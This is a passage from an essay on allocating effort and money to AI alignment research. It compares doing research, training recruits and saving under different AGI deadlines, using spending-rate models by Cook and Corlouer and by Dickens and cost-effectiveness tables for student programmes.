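The correction can also change which project a researcher picks. Suppose she can put the field 30 days ahead on a problem where progress can be scored reliably, or 10 days ahead on a conceptual problem where it can't. If AI agents speed up scored work in the last year as much as in the earlier illustration, the 30 days shrink to less than six hours and the 10 days to about two and a half days. The conceptual project's share of the research stock for its kind of work is also about three times the scored project's share for its kind. She should choose the conceptual project if both kinds of work matter equally and she is as likely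 to be working on the right question in one as in the other.

### Turning a share into a reduction in risk

To compare alignment research with some other way of doing good, we need to know how much it reduces the risk of catastrophe. Suppose each doubling of the research stock cuts that risk by 5 per cent of itself, so that a 10 per cent risk becomes 9.5 per cent. If a contribution makes the stock larger by a fraction s, then

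relative cut in risk = 1 − 0.95^(log₂(1 + s))

In the five-year illustration, a month's work by today's field makes the final stock about 0.6 per cent larger, so s is 0.006 and the risk falls by about 0.04 per cent in relative terms. A 10 per cent risk would fall by about 0.004 percentage points, or one chance in 23,000. One researcher-year would lower it by roughly one chance in a million.

The 5 per cent per doubling is a guess, and is the default in a 2026 calculator for people considering careers in AI safety. The calculator's creator, a first-year university student, took it from a forum comment that suggested 5 to 10 per cent. The student says that nobody has measured the figure and that they are less confident in it than in any other input. The month's work reduces the risk by 0.03 per cent in relative terms at 3 per cent per doubling, which counts as very sceptical in the calculator,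 and by 0.09 per cent at 10 per cent per doubling.

The comment replied to an older career estimate that divided the whole field's effect by the number of researchers. That overstates what one more person adds, because a field of 500 people probably has much more than half the chance of success of a field of 1,000. Counting in doublings of the field's size accounts for these diminishing returns.

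Some research may also do harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell. If a doubling has a 90 per cent chance of lowering the risk by 5 per cent and a 10 per cent chance of raising it by 5 per cent, the expected cut is only 4 per cent.

When the deadline is known, the better of research and recruitment is whichever adds more useful researcher-years. Both add to the same final stock, so the choice doesn't depend on the 5 per cent estimate of what a doubling is worth.

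### A model of how fast to spend

*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) calculates how quickly a single funder who controlled all the money set aside for reducing AI risk should spend it. Each year the funder divides the money between research, influence over AI developers and governments, and savings, which grow. The funder aims to maximize the chance that AGI goes well, averaged over its possible arrival dates.

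Their equation for research has the same form as the one used earlier for the surviving lead, with money in place of researchers and an extra term for work that goes out of date. In the same symbols, it is

dS/dt = (yearly spending on research)^0.3 × S^φ − 0.03 × S

The exponent of 0.3 gives steep diminishing returns. The funder has to spend ten times as much to double the speed of research in a given year, so a steady programme achieves far more than one burst at the end. Research gets easier as it accumulates if φ is positive, for example because earlier work has split the problem into pieces that more people can tackle, and harder if φ is negative, for example because newcomers have more to learn. Cook and Corlouer set φ to zero because they could not tell which effect was stronger. When they tried 0.5 and −0.5, the best schedule was to spend faster in both cases. They had not expected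 this for −0.5 and left it for later work.

Influence follows a similar equation, but it fades much faster, with a half-life of about three years, and gets more expensive as others compete for it. The model combines the two stocks into a single level of preparedness.

The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness increases, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Funders near the bottom of the curve gain little from a bit more work, so it can be best for them to save until they have enough money to reach the steep part. In one test, a funder with a tenth of the assumed money did best by saving, while one with ten times as much did best by spending very quickly.

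The best schedules spend between 5 and 35 per cent of capital a year during the 2020s. Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending 3 per cent at most. The highest rate applies if the median date for AGI is 2030 and AGI is hard to make safe. With a median of 2040 and medium difficulty, the rate is about 12 per cent. The lowest rates, around 5 or 6 per cent, apply with a median of 2050 and a hard problem, when the funder has time to save for the steep part of the curve.

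These schedules raise the chance of success by 5 to 15 per cent compared with spending only the investment return each year. These gains are relative, so a 15 per cent gain would raise a 20 per cent chance to 23 per cent. Compared with spending a constant 4 per cent of capital a year, the gain ranges from under 2 per cent, for a hard problem and a late date, to 39 per cent, for medium difficulty and a median date of 2030.

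The high rates depend on being fairly confident about the date and the difficulty. Cook later varied nearly all the inputs at once and found that the best fixed rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. He ran few samples and warned that more would give better results. He had also spent only five minutes thinking about some of the original inputs.

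### What the model leaves out

Cook and Corlouer expect that the model's biggest weakness is its lack of a separate term for research by people the funder doesn't pay. As rough substitutes, they suggest either letting research grow by itself in proportion to what the funder already has, or raising the discount rate to allow for the chance that somebody else solves the problem. The first option treats all outside growth as induced, in the sense used earlier. They also mention a radically different model, in which the funder only speeds up progress that would happen anyway. The surviving lead measures the effect of spending in that kind of model.

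A funder's own schedule still matters when others do a lot of research. Growth elsewhere makes everything the funder does a smaller share of the total, but with a known deadline, the best schedule is still the one that buys the most useful researcher-years.

When the deadline is uncertain, growth in the rest of the field is a reason to spend faster. If that growth is 21 per cent a year, a researcher-year makes up 4.6 times as large a share of the final stock when the deadline comes in two years as when it comes in ten. Money saved for the later date helps only if the deadline comes late, when each researcher-year makes up a smaller share. Adding this growth to the model would therefore probably raise the best spending rate, though nobody has published that calculation.

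Assuming a single funder is another simplification. An early reader of the work pointed out that someone who controls only part of the money has to consider how other funders will respond. If a small foundation saves while a large one spends heavily, their combined spending may come close to the best schedule even though neither follows it.

### Why a simpler model recommends less

Michael Dickens, who writes about how to give money effectively, built a simpler model and reached much lower rates. In it, a philanthropist decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest, without knowing when AGI will arrive or how much research is needed. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before the philanthropist has funded enough research; otherwise, humanity survives and any money left over can do further good.

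If the median date for AGI is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 per cent a year. If the median is a century away, the philanthropist should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 per cent a year. Even if the median is only ten years away, the best rate is 5 per cent a year for the first decade, then 1 or 2 per cent if AGI still hasn't come.

Much of the difference comes from how the models value leftover money. Cook and Corlouer's funder gets nothing from money that remains when AGI arrives, whereas Dickens's philanthropist wants to keep some. An earlier draft of Dickens's model also gave leftover money no value, and its best schedules spent a much larger part of the budget each decade, in some conditions all of it. A foundation that also cares about other causes should therefore prefer Dickens's later version on this point.

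Diminishing returns widen the gap between the two models' results. In Dickens's model, any amount of money turns into research at once, so the philanthropist loses nothing by waiting and then buying a lot of research. With Cook and Corlouer's exponent of 0.3, waiting to buy it in bulk is very wasteful. Their assumption is closer to how research works, since a field can't train experienced people the moment the money arrives. They also considered earlier AGI dates and included influence, which gets more expensive with delay. Even so, Cook's 4 to 6 per cent, which allows for uncertainty in the inputs, is close to Dickens's upper figure, so the two models disagree less than their headline results suggest.

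Neither set of percentages should guide spending today. When Cook and Corlouer wrote, 2030 was eight years away, and now it is about four. They assumed $4 billion for AI risk, but more than half the wealth behind that estimate belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after they wrote. One 2026 estimate puts this year's donations to AI safety non-profits at about $1.6 billion, growing by 60 per cent a year. That is well above Hazell's figure of hundreds of millions and equal to 40 per cent of Cook and Corlouer's starting fund. Their equations are still useful with new numbers.

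### Which deadline to plan for

A researcher or funder who thinks AI could arrive either soon or much later has to decide which case to prepare for. Forethought compares three dates for fully automated AI research (2027, 2035 and 2045) and asks for which date the same effort would achieve the most, leaving aside how likely each date is.

More time allows resources to grow. The effective altruism community, which has supplied much of the field's money, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and Forethought thinks a similar pace could plausibly continue for another 10 or 20 years. There would also be more ways to spend large sums later, because new organisations take time to build. But by then governments and other funders would have taken many of the best opportunities, and there would probably be less risk left to reduce.

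Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policy specialists who can start immediately should focus on the early date, while funders should focus on dates closer to 2035, because people will be scarcer than money if AI arrives soon. The early date is the better focus for a researcher if she could reduce the risk of an AI takeover by 30 to 50 per cent more in that case than in the 2035 case. On the estimates mentioned earlier, the future would be that much more valuable if takeover were avoided in 2035.

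This year's research passes that test when judged only by its share of the stock. The gap between 2027 and 2035 is also eight years, so with 21 per cent growth, a researcher-year done now makes up 4.6 times as large a share of the stock in 2027 as in 2035. Even at 10 per cent growth, the ratio is 2.1. This assumes that doubling the stock reduces risk equally at both dates.

The choice is closer for funders. Money invested at 8.5 per cent nearly doubles in eight years, which reduces the 4.6 to about 2.4. That still favours spending early unless haste wastes roughly 36 to 46 per cent of the money, based on Forethought's two sets of estimates. A funder with billions to give away in a year could quite possibly waste that much, but a donor who can immediately pay for one more experienced researcher is unlikely to. Small donors should therefore probably follow the advice for researchers.

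Wrongly preparing for an early date may also do less harm than wrongly preparing for a late one. A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* expects work aimed at short timelines to remain fairly useful if AI takes longer, and work aimed at long timelines to hold up less well if AI comes sooner. The commenter offers no data, but the claim makes sense for research. A method that works in 2027 can still help in 2035, while a programme that produces its first researchers in 2033 is too late if AI arrives in 2027.

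### Discounting research that comes later

Programmes that train researchers pay now for research that may be years away. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published models of several such programmes. The model in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of full-time work done today by a professional machine learning scientist of average ability at the peak of her career. Her topic is as relevant to safety as protecting AI models against inputs designed to fool them. A year's work by a scientist who is ten times as able, on a topic ten times as relevant, counts as 100 quality-adjusted research years.

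| Programme | Cost | Quality-adjusted research years | Per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high-school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| For comparison: one outstanding scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
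| For comparison: one outstanding PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The model estimates each participant's research over 60 years and subtracts what she would have done without the programme. It then adjusts for low productivity early in a career and for people who leave AI research, and discounts future research by 20 per cent a year. Together, these adjustments divide the estimate for the Atlas Fellowship by about 70, because its participants are so young, but divide the student group's by only about 20, because some of its members are already doing PhDs.

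Most of the inputs are quick guesses by the Center's staff and people who run programmes. Switching between two plausible views of which topics are relevant could change a result a thousandfold. In the companion estimates for professionals, one social event at a machine-learning conference, costing $5,200, is estimated to produce 150 research years, more than any programme in the table. That is hard to believe, so these models are better used for comparing assumptions than for comparing programmes.

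The 20 per cent discount deserves more attention than the totals. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* justifies it on the grounds that new topics often grow exponentially, so early work is more neglected and more influential. For example, if mechanistic interpretability had started a year earlier, it might have 20 per cent more researchers now.

That argument assumes that the work that started a topic causes its growth. The formula for the surviving lead gives a discount of exactly 20 per cent when the field grows by 25 per cent a year and earlier work causes all of that growth. If earlier work causes only a quarter of the growth, the discount should be about 5 per cent. If it causes none of the growth and there is no crowding, research is worth the same in any year before the deadline.

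An uncertain deadline is a better reason for a high discount rate. If the deadline has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, research planned for next year has a 10 per cent chance of coming too late. Adding the 5 per cent for induced growth gives a rate of about 15 per cent a year, and crowding would raise it further. The Center's 20 per cent is therefore defensible, but mostly because the deadline is uncertain, which the Center mentions only in passing.

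The value of recruiting students depends heavily on the discount rate. Someone who will start research in eight years counts for about a sixth as much as someone who starts today if the discount is 20 per cent a year, but nearly two-thirds as much if it is 5 per cent. In the Center's model, the student group ranks first at very high discount rates and joint last at very low ones. A programme that expects an early deadline should therefore recruit older students or people who already do research. If the deadline is known to be five years away, no yearly discount is adequate, because any work a student does after that is worth nothing.

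### When recruitment stops paying

The calculations below are illustrative. An experienced researcher can spend this year on research, which adds one researcher-year, or on training four people. One of the four would not otherwise have entered the field, the same fraction as in the earlier MATS example. That person starts work when the training year ends.

The career calculator counts a new graduate's first two years at 0.3 of an average researcher's output, the next two at 0.7 and later years at 0.8. These figures come from Norwegian universities, where the less productive half of researchers produced 15 per cent of the work. The data compare different academics rather than tracking how one person improves, so the figures only roughly represent a recruit's progress.

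If the deadline is two years away, the recruit has one year to work and adds 0.3 researcher-years. If it is ten years away, she has nine years to work and adds six researcher-years. An established machine-learning researcher who changes field might add 0.7 researcher-years in her first year of work, while an undergraduate with four more years of study adds nothing for five years.

| Person the programme adds | By a 2-year deadline | By a 5-year deadline | By a 10-year deadline | Recruitment pays if the deadline is more than |
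|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established machine-learning researcher | 0.7 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 2.4 years away |
| New graduate | 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.6 years away |
| Undergraduate with four years of study left | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 7.6 years away |

The last column shows when the recruit's work overtakes the year of research that her supervisor gave up. If a ten-year deadline were certain, then after about six years and five months, training a new graduate would no longer add more research than it took away, and everyone who could do research should do it. Growth in the rest of the field doesn't affect that date, because it shrinks the supervisor's and the recruit's shares of the work equally.

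How far away the deadline must be for training to be worthwhile depends on how many recruits are additional, how productive the supervisor is, and how relevant this year's research is. If she adds two new graduates to the field, the deadline must be at least 2.7 years away. The minimum is also 2.7 years if this year's research is only half as relevant as what the recruit will do later. It rises to five years if half her recruits would have entered the field anyway, so that a year's training adds only half a person, or if she is twice as productive as an average researcher.

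Recruits who train others improve the ten-year case only moderately. Suppose the new graduate spends her fifth working year training people and adds one person to the field. She gives up 0.8 researcher-years, and the new person contributes two before the deadline, so the total rises from 6 to 7.2.

Dickens tried a similar comparison with his model. He assumed that recruitment has a 20 per cent annual return, that the field has done 1 per cent of the work it needs, and that the median date for AGI is 2050. Under these assumptions, the best plan was to only build capacity until 2050. He wasn't sure he had modelled it correctly, and the plan would leave almost none of the needed work done if AGI came early.

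When the deadline is uncertain, we have to compare the options by their effect on risk, because a researcher-year adds proportionally more to a smaller stock. If each doubling of the stock cuts risk by 5 per cent and growth is 21 per cent a year, the two uses of the experienced researcher's year compare as follows.

| Use of one year | Cut in risk with a 2-year deadline | Cut in risk with a 10-year deadline |
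|---|---|---|
| Research | 16 millionths of the risk | 3 millionths |
| Training, which adds one new graduate | 5 millionths | 21 millionths |

If these are the only two possible deadlines, she should do research when the chance of the early one is above about 61 per cent, and train people otherwise. If the risk is twice as high with the early deadline, the threshold falls to about 44 per cent. Ord puts the chance of dangerously powerful AI within five years at about one in five, so on these assumptions he should favour training people. Someone who thinks two years is the most likely outcome should favour research instead.

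### What the funder should do with the money

The funder with $1 million can also pay for training. Suppose the money adds five new graduates to the field after a year.

| Use of $1 million | Researcher-years by a 2-year deadline | By a 10-year deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Research now | 4 | 4 |
| Saved at 8.5% and spent in the last year | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| Training, if others pay the recruits' salaries | 1.5 | 30 |
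| Training, if the funder pays the salaries too (per $1 million in total) | 0.7 | 3.6 |

With ten years to go, training is either by far the best use of the money or the worst, depending on who pays the recruits' salaries. Salaries for five recruits who each work for nine years total more than $11 million. If the field has money but lacks people, somebody else will pay them. If it lacks money, the recruits will compete for salaries that could have gone to more experienced researchers. Zurek's evidence on the shortage of senior researchers, and the money expected from Anthropic's staff, suggest that people will be scarcer than money. That favours training now, provided it produces people who can supervise others.

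With two years to go, saving looks slightly better than research in the table, but only if the funder can find suitable people to hire in the final year. A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, a 2026 post about whether to give immediately, argues that attention will be scarcer than money by then, especially for important projects that are hard to evaluate. A gain of 8.5 per cent is not worth the risk of failing to find those people, so the funder should pay for research now, preferably by people who need no training.

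*We need unhobbled donors*, another 2026 post, goes further and claims that the discount rate on spending is extremely high, because a dollar in 2026 can buy things that a dollar in 2028 cannot. Its examples are mostly political, such as the midterm elections and an AI policy that the US government is still working out. Those opportunities expire in a way that a researcher-year doesn't, so the claim is a poor guide to funding alignment research unless the deadline is close.

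Saving for ten years looks twice as good as research now, but the advantage disappears if the cost of a researcher-year also rises by 8.5 per cent a year. Crowding also reduces the advantage, because the field is most crowded in the last year.

The best reason to save some money is that it could later pay for AI labour. Forethought points out that once an AI system can do a job, a funder could employ as many copies as the money allows, without having to find or train them. These copies would suit work that can be scored reliably, while money spent today would go to people and to conceptual problems that AI agents can't yet handle.

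The funder would still need to know when to spend the savings. Cook and Corlouer tested a "fire alarm", a period in which everyone knows that AGI is about to arrive. Being able to spend a tenth of the money during six months of warning improved their result by 36 per cent. But the same early reader noticed that the value of this late spending depends on whether the model counts money in dollars or in millions, so the 36 per cent isn't reliable. And if AGI arrives without a warning, the savings will have paid for no research.
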